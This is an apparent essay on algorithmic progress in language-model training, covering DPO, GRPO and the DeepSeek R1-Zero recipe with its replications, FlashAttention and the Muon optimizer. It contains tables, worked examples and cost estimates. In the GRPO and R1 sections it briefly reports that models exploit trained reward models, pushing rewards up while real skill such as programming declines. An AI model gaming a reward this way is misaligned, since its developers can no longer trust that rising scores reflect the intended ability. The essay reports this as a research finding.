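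The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to the one in the dataset. The models had about 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

These results show that simple updates can be enough, but I doubt they show PPO at its best. In the Llama test, PPO's answers averaged about 16 tokens and DPO's 104, which suggests the PPO run had gone wrong. Even so, specialists had set up that run, which is a reason to prefer a method with fewer settings.

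### Fresh answers matter more than the formula

DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, while PPO and RLOO learn from answers that the model writes during training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied this difference separately from the choice of formula. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often they copied the latest parameters to the model that generated the answers. They also tested GRPO, a relative of PPO without a value model, and trained separate models for mathematics and general instructions.

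| Training | Mathematics (Math500) | Instructions (AlpacaEval win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, fixed answers | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new parameters every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new parameters every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

With fresh answers, DPO matched GRPO in mathematics and did somewhat better on this test of instructions. Updating the copy every 100 steps was enough in mathematics, where DPO scored 58.9%. So the formula works well, and most of DPO's weakness comes from training on old answers. But a reward model or an answer checker has to judge the fresh answers, which brings back much of the machinery that DPO had removed.

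Researchers have also proposed many changes to the formula, but the largest controlled test found little benefit from them. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 versions of DPO, five times each, and tested it on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. No version beat the original by a statistically significant margin, though one scored 4.1 points higher, and five runs are too few to rule out a real improvement. Only one version, SimPO, differed significantly from the original, scoring 11.5 points lower. With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, SimPO came first, at 85.8% against 83.9% for the original, so a developer who tested only the smaller model to save money would have rejected it.

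Li's whole project, about 240 training runs, took some 235 chip-hours, which would cost about $350 to $700 at rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

### Was the idea years late?

The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) traces the formula for the best model to papers from 2007 and 2019, and Rafailov and colleagues also credit it to earlier work. They added the step of solving that formula for the reward and cancelling Z(x), which takes a few lines of algebra.

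Suitable models and data also existed well before 2023. The film review experiment used a version of GPT-2, from 2019, and the comparisons of Reddit summaries came from a project that OpenAI published in 2020. The test was also cheap. One pass over those 93,000 comparisons with a 6-billion-parameter model, at no more than 512 tokens per answer, takes at most about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would cost $6 to $26 at the prices Denain and Wu assume. By these dates, DPO arrived two and a half to four years after somebody could have shown that it worked.

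For most of that time, few people had a reason to look for a simpler method. RLHF became important to language models only with InstructGPT in March 2022 and ChatGPT that November. DPO appeared in May 2023, 14 months after InstructGPT.

The history of RLHF probably added to the delay. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, in which a program takes many actions and the environment responds to each. They kept treating the problem that way when they moved to language, although a reward model judges only the finished answer. The formula for the best model also looked useless in practice because of Z(x). OpenAI had the people best placed to find the shortcut, but they had less need of it than most because they already had a method that worked. Schulman, who invented PPO, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, as did Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on learning from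 human preferences.

REINFORCE was adopted late for a different reason. Earlier experiments had found that it failed on language, but Ahmadian and colleagues point out that those models had started from random or weak parameters. The finding was correct for those models but no longer applied once strong pretrained ones existed. The weak incentive to remove parts from a working method may also have contributed, since teams kept copying clipping even though turning it off is a trivial change to a program.

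The gain from DPO was mostly convenience. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists RLHF and DPO among the advances that can't really be expressed as savings in training compute. DPO would have directly saved little compute for InstructGPT, whose final stage used only 1.6% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. In tests for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), PPO reached its best results in under 16 chip-hours and DPO finished in under 12. RLHF itself had brought the large gain. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it was worth more than a 130-fold increase in training compute on three benchmarks, because the smallest InstructGPT beat the full GPT-3.

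DPO therefore supports Yudkowsky's view in one respect, because nobody did a short and useful piece of algebra for years, although the means to test it were available. But DPO fits Christiano's view better on the size of the gain and the speed of the discovery. A company that could already run PPO well lost little by not having DPO, and outsiders found it about a year after many people began to want it.

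## Reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and its cheap replications

A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests, so training on these tasks doesn't need a reward model to predict what people will like. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that rewarding correct final answers was enough to teach a base model to reason at length. The model's score on a difficult mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in a training run that cost about $200,000. Most of the ingredients had been public since 2022, and other teams soon repeated parts of the result for far less money.

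### Learning from correct attempts

Two months after the first chain-of-thought paper, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) came close to the later recipe. The team started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and gave it a few worked examples. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set, and the team kept the attempts that ended in the right answer. When the model failed a question, the team showed it the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and added the result to the training data without the hint. The team then trained the original model to imitate this data. The improved model tried the questions again, and the loop repeated until its scores stopped rising.

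STaR raised accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 36.6% to 72.5%, about the same as a GPT-3 model 30 times the size trained to answer directly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

Zelikman and colleagues noted that their loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. But the model learned from its failures only through the hints. Sampling more varied attempts made the model worse, because more of them reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

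### Scoring steps and searching trees

If a model can be right for the wrong reasons, it seems sensible to reward the reasoning as well. A process reward model does this by scoring each step of a solution. Training one requires step-by-step labels, which are expensive and often wrong. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, notes that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully prepared OpenAI dataset, are incorrect. Even so, the paper found scoring steps worked better than scoring only whole answers.

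Another approach, modeled on AlphaGo, splits a solution into parts, explores several continuations of each, and uses a value model to choose which to pursue.

DeepSeek tried process reward models and tree search again while developing its reasoning model, R1, but gave up on both. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), process reward models were difficult to use because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and even harder to judge, and because the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Tree search was difficult because the number of possible continuations grows far faster in text than in a board game. Limiting the branches trapped the model in poor solutions, and DeepSeek couldn't train a value model good enough to guide the search. The paper adds that these failures don't prove the methods can't work.

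### OpenAI shows a result without a method

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model that December. The full model solved 79.2% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised GPT-4o's score only to 13.4%, so o1's advantage didn't come just from doing more computation per question.

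OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason in a long chain of thought. It did not disclose the algorithm, reward, data or amount of compute, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek published a training method that produced similar scores, but outsiders can't tell how closely it resembles OpenAI's.

### How GRPO works

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024. It simplifies PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, by removing the value model. Each round of training has five steps:

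1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A program or a reward model gives each answer a reward, *r*.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer is than the rest of its group: A = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training makes the tokens of answers with positive advantages more probable and those of answers with negative advantages less probable.
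5. As in PPO, clipping limits each update and a penalty discourages drift from the reference model.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and gets a reward of 1 for each of the two correct ones and 0 for each of the six wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, but training pushes the model towards each correct answer more strongly than it pushes it away from each wrong one. The rarer correct answers are, the larger the advantage each one gets. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65.

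If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore needs questions that the model solves only some of the time.

Clipping uses the ratio ρ of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. The algorithm maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A, where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, if a token in a correct answer started with a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% does not increase this quantity further.

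GRPO is closely related to RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others. In the example, RLOO would give +0.86 and −0.29, the same three-to-one ratio as GRPO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation only changes how much each question counts relative to the others.

GRPO was convenient but probably not essential. In a DeepSeek test on competition problems, PPO with a common default setting did much worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well once the team tuned that setting. Some later versions of GRPO are even simpler. For example, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves out the drift penalty.

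*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters. The model wrote 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens for each question, and a separate, trained reward model scored them. GRPO raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The gain was useful, but it would have been hard to predict from it what the algorithm would achieve a year later.

### The R1-Zero recipe

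*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. They skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions, because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. They used a short template to tell the model to reason before answering and to mark the two parts with tags.

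The reward gave equal weight to getting the correct answer and using the tags. A program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones and ran code for programming contests against tests. The team didn't use a trained reward model because it had found that models learn to exploit one during long training.

At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long. The team doubled this limit after step 8,200, when scores and answer lengths both jumped.

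R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the team took the most common of several answers. The practical gain was somewhat smaller than the starting score suggests, because DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, built from the same base, already scored 39.2%.

The model also began to check its work during this stage of training, which included no examples of checking. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. But the base model had seen plenty of mathematical reasoning in pretraining, so reinforcement learning may have made an existing behavior more common instead of creating it.

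R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the released product, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples, a second round of imitation and some training on human preferences. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME. It also solved 75% of the 2025 problems, compared with 22% for the chat model and 80% for o1. Those problems appeared after R1's training, so memorised answers can't explain most of the gain.

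R1 was still behind the full o1 on a broader measure, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. R1 scores 139.3, compared with 142.3 for the full o1 and 135.2 for the o1 preview.

### What the $294,000 covered

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. *DeepSeek-R1* estimates the cost at $202,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. Preparing the extra training data for R1 cost another $10,000, and training R1 cost $82,000, for a total of $294,000.

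That total leaves out the base model. Training DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule, ten times GPT-3's training compute. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, this would cost between $4 million and $19 million, so R1-Zero's training raised the cost by only 1% to 5%. The total also leaves out salaries, the abandoned work on process rewards and tree search, and trials on smaller models.

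### Five attempts to repeat it

DeepSeek released R1 and R1-Zero for anyone to download, but not the code used to train them. Other teams rebuilt the method within weeks, mostly using Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, made the cheapest replication, TinyZero, in January 2025. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For less than $30, the model learned to try combinations, check them and start again. A model with 0.5 billion parameters only guessed. TinyZero reproduced the change in behaviour, but only on one narrow game.

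Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the company StepFun and Tsinghua University, tested how much of DeepSeek's algorithm was necessary. The team used plain PPO with no drift penalty on a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had trained the same model with its own recipe and reached 47.0% on the AIME. Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 48.1% in a tenth as many steps.

DAPO, by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that details mattered more than this suggests. Basic GRPO brought the same 32-billion-parameter model to only 30%, and a few changes raised it to 50%. The last change added eight points by replacing questions where the model's answers were all correct or all wrong.

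Zichen Liu and colleagues, mainly at Sea AI Lab in Singapore, corrected a different flaw. The original GRPO formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer is penalized a tenth as much as each token in a wrong 100-token answer. This encourages the model to make its wrong answers longer. Their version, Dr. GRPO, no longer divides by length or by the standard deviation. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in 27 hours on eight A100 chips. The model scored 43.3% on AIME, or 13 of the 30 problems, so one lucky answer would change the score by more than three points.

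DeepScaleR, another Berkeley project, started from a small model already trained to imitate R1's answers. It therefore shows that reinforcement learning can improve such a model further, but not that the recipe works without that earlier training. The team saved compute by limiting answers to 8,000 tokens at first and raising the limit in stages to 24,000.

| Run | Starting model | Reported cost or length | AIME 2024 |
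|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion parameters | $202,000 | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek's smaller run | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | More than 10,000 steps | 47.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | A tenth of the steps of DeepSeek's smaller run | 48.1% |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Half the steps of DeepSeek's smaller run | 50% |
| Dr. GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 27 hours on eight A100 chips | 43.3% |
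| DeepScaleR | Model trained on R1's answers, 1.5 billion | 3,800 A100 chip-hours, about $4,500 | 43.1% |
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Under $30 | Not tested |

All five reproduced some of the effect, and two beat DeepSeek's own result with the same 32-billion-parameter model. None came near R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek used nearly the same recipe for both of its runs, so the gap between them suggests that the base model accounts for most of this difference. Training the 32-billion-parameter model to imitate R1, without reinforcement learning of its own, brought it to 72.6%.

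### Further gains cost much more

The recipe was cheap partly because developers had spent so little on this kind of training. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that its Grok 4 model had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

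The charts OpenAI published with o1 show how slowly scores rise with compute. They give no absolute amounts, but a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the AIME score from roughly 33% to 66%. Giving the trained model a hundred times as much compute to answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. A tenfold increase in compute therefore raised the score more when used for answering than for training, although users pay for answering compute with every question, whereas a company pays for training once.

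Khatri, Madaan and colleagues found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) that scores follow an S-shaped curve as training compute increases, rising quickly and then levelling off. Some design choices raised the maximum score, while many others only changed how quickly the model approached it. Their recommended recipe, ScaleRL, was predictable enough that they could forecast the result of a 100,000 chip-hour run from its early part. The whole study took more than 400,000 chip-hours, 2.7 times what DeepSeek reported for R1. A small team can spend $30 to test whether the method works, but comparing versions of it at scale is no longer cheap.

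Progress continued as costs rose. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. Those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. The fourth, which covers unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

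The method is harder to use where checks are slow or unreliable. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long, and R1 solved 49.2% of a set of real software problems, compared with 42.0% for the chat model. SWE-RL, which *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes, avoids this delay by comparing a proposed repair with the one programmers made, and its medium-sized model solved 41.0%. For writing, DeepSeek had to go back to a trained reward model. It used this model for only the last 400 steps of R1's training, because with longer use the reward kept rising while R1's programming got worse.

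### Why it had not worked in public before

The strength of the base model explains much of the delay. A model trained with GRPO learns only when at least one answer in a group is correct. If every question were equally hard, a model that solves 15.6% of them would get at least one correct answer in a group of 16 about 93% of the time. That falls to 15% for a model that solves 1%, and to less than 2% for one that solves 0.1%.

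DeepSeek ran into this limit itself. Its first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, did not meaningfully improve AIME results. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek saw large gains only after it moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters.

A model's earlier training mattered as well as its size. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had prepared specially for mathematics, scored 22.3% on the AIME after DeepSeek trained it further, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. Alibaba had released the model in August 2024, a month before the o1 preview, so it could not have been trained on o1's answers. The paper's wording suggests that DeepSeek also ran this experiment before o1 appeared, which would make its discovery independent of o1, but the date may refer only to the model's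 release.

These experiments help show how early the recipe could have worked. The 230-billion-parameter model was DeepSeek-V2, which came out in May 2024, so the recipe could have worked at least eight months before DeepSeek published it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, DeepSeek-V2 scores 125.5 and the original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8. If GPT-4's base model was an equally good starting point, OpenAI could have used the recipe 18 months before it released the o1 preview. This estimate is rough because the index measures finished chat models and GPT-4's score could plausibly lie anywhere from 115 to 133.

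Short answers were another obstacle. R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on problems from 2024 mathematics contests, more than eight times the 1,024-token limit in *DeepSeekMath*. A model held to that limit can't learn that checking its work for several pages improves its results. Raising the limit is a trivial change to a program, but longer answers take more compute, and a weak model mostly fills the extra length with repetition.

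Researchers worked on rewards for reasoning throughout this period, but they tended to add parts. For example, *DeepSeekMath* used an answer checker to label solutions, trained a reward model on those labels, and then used the reward model to train the main model. R1-Zero used the checker directly. The extra step made sense at the time, since the paper's own tests favoured more detailed rewards. But those tests used short answers and a model with 1.3 billion parameters, so they were a poor guide to a much larger model that could reason at length before answering.

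The case fits Christiano's view better than chain-of-thought prompting does. The recipe needed a strong base model that cost millions of dollars. At least two companies had it working within about two years of the earliest plausible date, and outsiders repeated it within weeks of publication. But the gain was very large, and the method was simpler than most of what researchers had been trying. STaR had used the same reward in 2022, and the later recipe mainly added penalties for wrong answers, more attempts per question and room for longer reasoning. Yudkowsky's view explains why researchers spent so long on more elaborate rewards, though the simple reward would have done little for most earlier models because they were too weak.

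## FlashAttention and Muon: speedups from very small teams

FlashAttention and Muon make training faster, and researchers could test both on models that train in minutes or days. Unlike the R1-Zero recipe, neither needed an expensive base model. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), by a team of five academics, sped up a calculation that every transformer performs. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), by a group of seven, introduced a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters. Developers of very large models have since adopted both, but researchers still disagree about how much Muon saves at that size.

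### Attention and the memory of a graphics chip

Attention is the step in which a model relates the tokens of a passage to one another. The model computes three short lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. Multiplying one token's query by another's key, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a score for how much the second token matters to the first. A function called softmax turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output for the token is the average of all the values, using those weights. For a whole passage, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, this is

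S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), output = PV

The matrices S and P each have one entry for every pair of tokens, which is about 1 million for a passage of 1,024 tokens and 268 million for a passage of 16,384.

A graphics chip keeps most of its data in a large, slow memory and does its arithmetic in many small processors, each with a tiny, fast memory. Nvidia's A100 has at least 40 gigabytes of slow memory, which moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. Each of its 108 processors has only 192 kilobytes of fast memory, but together these fast memories move about 19 terabytes a second.

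The usual program wrote S to the slow memory, read it back to compute P, then wrote P out and read that back too. In a test on GPT-2 medium, attention moved 40.3 gigabytes and took 41.7 milliseconds. At the A100's memory speed, moving that much data takes 20 to 27 milliseconds, so the chip spent at least about half its time on transfers.

Many researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it with fewer operations. Dao and colleagues point out that many of these methods were no faster in practice, because they cut arithmetic when memory access was the bottleneck. FlashAttention does slightly more arithmetic than the standard implementation and gives the exact result.

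### Computing softmax in pieces

FlashAttention splits the matrices into blocks that fit in fast memory, a technique called tiling, and never writes S or P to slow memory. Softmax makes this difficult because it divides by a total over all the scores, which the program can't finish computing until it reaches the last block. To prevent overflow, the program also subtracts the largest score so far before taking exponentials, but a later block may contain a larger one. FlashAttention therefore keeps running sums and corrects them as it goes.

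Suppose a token has four scores, in two blocks, and each value is a single number:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Values | 10, 20 | 30, 40 |
| Largest score | 2 | 3 |
| Exponentials after subtracting it | 0.368, 1 | 1, 0.135 |
| Sum of exponentials | 1.37 | 1.14 |
| Sum of exponentials × values | 23.68 | 35.41 |

The program computed the sums for block 1 using 2 as the largest score, but the largest score overall is 3. Multiplying the sums by e^(2 − 3), or 0.368, corrects them to 0.50 and 8.71. Adding the sums for block 2 gives 1.64 and 44.12, so the output is 44.12 ÷ 1.64, or 26.9. Applying softmax to all four scores at once gives the same answer. The program can merge a third block in the same way, and between blocks it needs to store only the largest score so far and the two sums.

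Training also works backwards through attention, which requires P again. FlashAttention recomputes P block by block instead of storing it. In the GPT-2 test, this increased arithmetic by 13%, but data traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can make fundamentally fewer transfers across the whole range of fast-memory sizes.

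### How much time it saved

Attention is only part of training, so whole runs sped up less. If attention took 20% of the time and became five times as fast, a run would finish 16% sooner. These runs used eight A100 chips:

| Model | Program for comparison | Its time | FlashAttention | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Nvidia's record-setting code | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 1.15× |
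| GPT-2 small | Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 2.7 days | 3.5× |
| GPT-2 small | Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 2.7 days | 1.7× |
| GPT-2 medium | Hugging Face | 21.0 days | 6.9 days | 3.0× |
| GPT-2 medium | Megatron-LM | 11.5 days | 6.9 days | 1.7× |

FlashAttention's speedup depends heavily on the code it is compared with. Hugging Face's code was popular but slow, and Megatron-LM, Nvidia's library for training large models, was already twice as fast on the small model. The speedup over the code behind Nvidia's BERT record was much smaller, partly because BERT processes only 512 tokens at a time.

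FlashAttention helps more with longer passages. GPT-2 small with FlashAttention trained on passages of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, less time than Megatron-LM needed for passages of 1,024, and the longer passages lowered its perplexity from 18.2 to 17.5. FlashAttention also used up to 20 times less memory than other exact attention methods. These savings have become more valuable as models have begun to process whole books and generate thousands of tokens of reasoning.

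FlashAttention has to be rewritten as chips change. Dao and colleagues warned that it might not carry over from one chip design to the next. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), FlashAttention-2 divided the work better among a chip's processors. The third version targeted Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the fourth targeted its Blackwell chips.

### Nvidia and Google had the parts

Milakov and Gimelshein, two Nvidia researchers, published the running softmax in 2018. In December 2021, Rabe and Staats at Google showed that attention doesn't need to store the full matrix, but they aimed to save memory, not time. Nvidia engineer Young-Jun Ko had also written fast attention code, which Dao and colleagues used as their starting point for FlashAttention. They thanked Ko, Rabe and Staats for their help.

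The academics brought the habit of counting memory transfers, which was already common in database research and image processing, and combined parts that had come from different groups, as EfficientZero's had. FlashAttention could have been built about four years earlier, once the running softmax existed. Nvidia had already achieved most of the speedup for short passages. The delay mattered more for longer passages, which few people trained on, partly because attention was so slow.

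### How Muon changes an update

FlashAttention performs the same calculations in less time, while Muon changes what a model learns from each batch of text. After each batch, the training program calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. A single batch gives a noisy estimate, so optimizers use momentum, a running average of recent gradients:

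M = β × previous M + (1 − β) × current gradient

With β = 0.9, a parameter whose gradient is always 1 has an average of 1. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the average soon swings only between about 0.05 and −0.05. Momentum therefore keeps the steady part of the gradient and cancels most of the noise.

AdamW, the standard optimizer for nearly a decade, then divides each parameter's average by the typical size of its recent gradients, treating every parameter separately. Muon instead works on whole matrices, because most of a model's parameters form matrices that turn one list of numbers into another. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values measure the amount of stretching. In a typical momentum matrix, a few singular values are much larger than the rest, so an ordinary update changes the layer mainly in a few directions.

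Muon orthogonalises the update, making its singular values roughly equal. If the update is M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions, Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ. An update that would stretch one direction by 10 and another by 0.1 now stretches both by about 1, so the model also learns from the weaker signal. Researchers do not fully understand why this helps. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* reports that accurate orthogonalisation alone does not explain the results.

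Calculating U and V exactly at every step would take too long. Muon uses the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication, the operation that graphics chips do best. Its simplest form repeats

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

Each step changes every singular value *s* to 1.5*s* − 0.5*s*³ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. A value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 1.00 over four steps. But a value of 0.01 grows by only about half at each step and reaches 0.08 after five.

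Jordan's group added a term and chose coefficients that raise small values faster:

*s* ← 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵

Now 0.01 becomes 0.03, then 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and 0.70. Five steps bring the values to between about 0.7 and 1.1 unless they start extremely small, though they never settle at exactly 1. Jordan (2024) reports in *Modded-NanoGPT* that the remaining variation hardly matters.

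Muon also had forerunners at a large company. In 2018, Google researchers published Shampoo, an optimizer that treats parameters as matrices, followed by a version for larger models in 2020. In 2024, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested using Newton–Schulz to calculate Shampoo's updates. Bernstein sent Jordan a draft, and both later became co-authors of Muon.

### A contest that costs a few dollars to enter

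Jordan's group developed Muon in public contests to train small models as fast as possible. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. The baseline, Andrej Karpathy's program, took 45 minutes.

| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's program |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Larger adjustments, better encoding of word positions |
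| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | Attention over much longer passages, using a new library |
| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Several smaller changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 77th record |

Muon's first record run was 1.26 times as fast as the previous record. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that run would cost $5 to $10, and the record run of March 2026 would cost less than 60 cents. Contestants have to submit enough runs to show that their result is not luck, but testing an idea is still very cheap.

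METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traced the ideas behind the 77 records. The contest mostly tested which published ideas worked together. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest contributed a further 1.6. Of the first 20 records, only Muon's used an invented idea.

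The contest's small scale is also its main weakness. Jordan concedes that some of the tricks probably won't work on large models. But when he tried the October 2024 recipe on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it matched GPT-2 on a common-sense test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program. Karpathy has since moved many of the contest's improvements into nanochat, according to a note that Willison (2026) republished.

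AI agents have looked for the same kind of speedup with far more runs. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) described two weeks in which agents made about 10,000 runs on a track where contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings. The agents used around 14,000 chip-hours and cut training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. This 2% improvement suggests that people had already found most of what this kind of search can find on that track, though it is weak evidence about ideas outside the track's rules.

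### From small models to a trillion parameters

The Chinese company Moonshot AI adopted Muon within months. In early 2025 it released Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. *MuonAll* (2025) explains that Moonshot modified Muon by adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, and adjusting the size of the updates. The adjustment lets developers keep the settings they had tuned for AdamW, according to the documentation for PyTorch, the standard software library that now includes Muon.

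According to *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Moonshot reported that Muon matched AdamW's loss with about 52% of the training compute. The company then used a variant to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the run processed 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, a sudden rise in error that can ruin training. It also lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers chose Muon.

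In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) doubted the twofold saving. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned each optimizer separately, which earlier studies often had not done. On a small model, AdamW itself became twice as fast when they changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe. Many claims of a twofold gain were therefore based on comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW.

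The best optimizers were up to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon also lost its lead over two similar optimizers when models trained on much more text. Moonshot had compared Muon with AdamW only at Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, while most developers now train on far more text per parameter. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) also found a modest gain. Muon needed 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW.

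A speedup that shrinks from 1.4 times in small models to 1.1 times in medium ones might vanish in large ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that weight decay causes the decline. The size of a matrix often has little effect on the model's output, because later steps rescale the result, but it determines how far an update of a given size turns the matrix. Weight decay controls the matrix's size only indirectly. Their method, Hyperball, fixes the size of both the matrix and the update. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup was again about 10% with Muon alone but 20 to 30% with Muon and Hyperball, and the advantage grew with longer training.

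They also trained models with 8 billion parameters, and Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. AdamW would need roughly twice as many tokens to close that gap, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. This gives only limited support to Moonshot's figure, because the team chose the settings for both runs by hand, a weakness the 2025 study had found in earlier work. The comparison also combines the effects of Muon and Hyperball.

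### Savings in text, time and final quality

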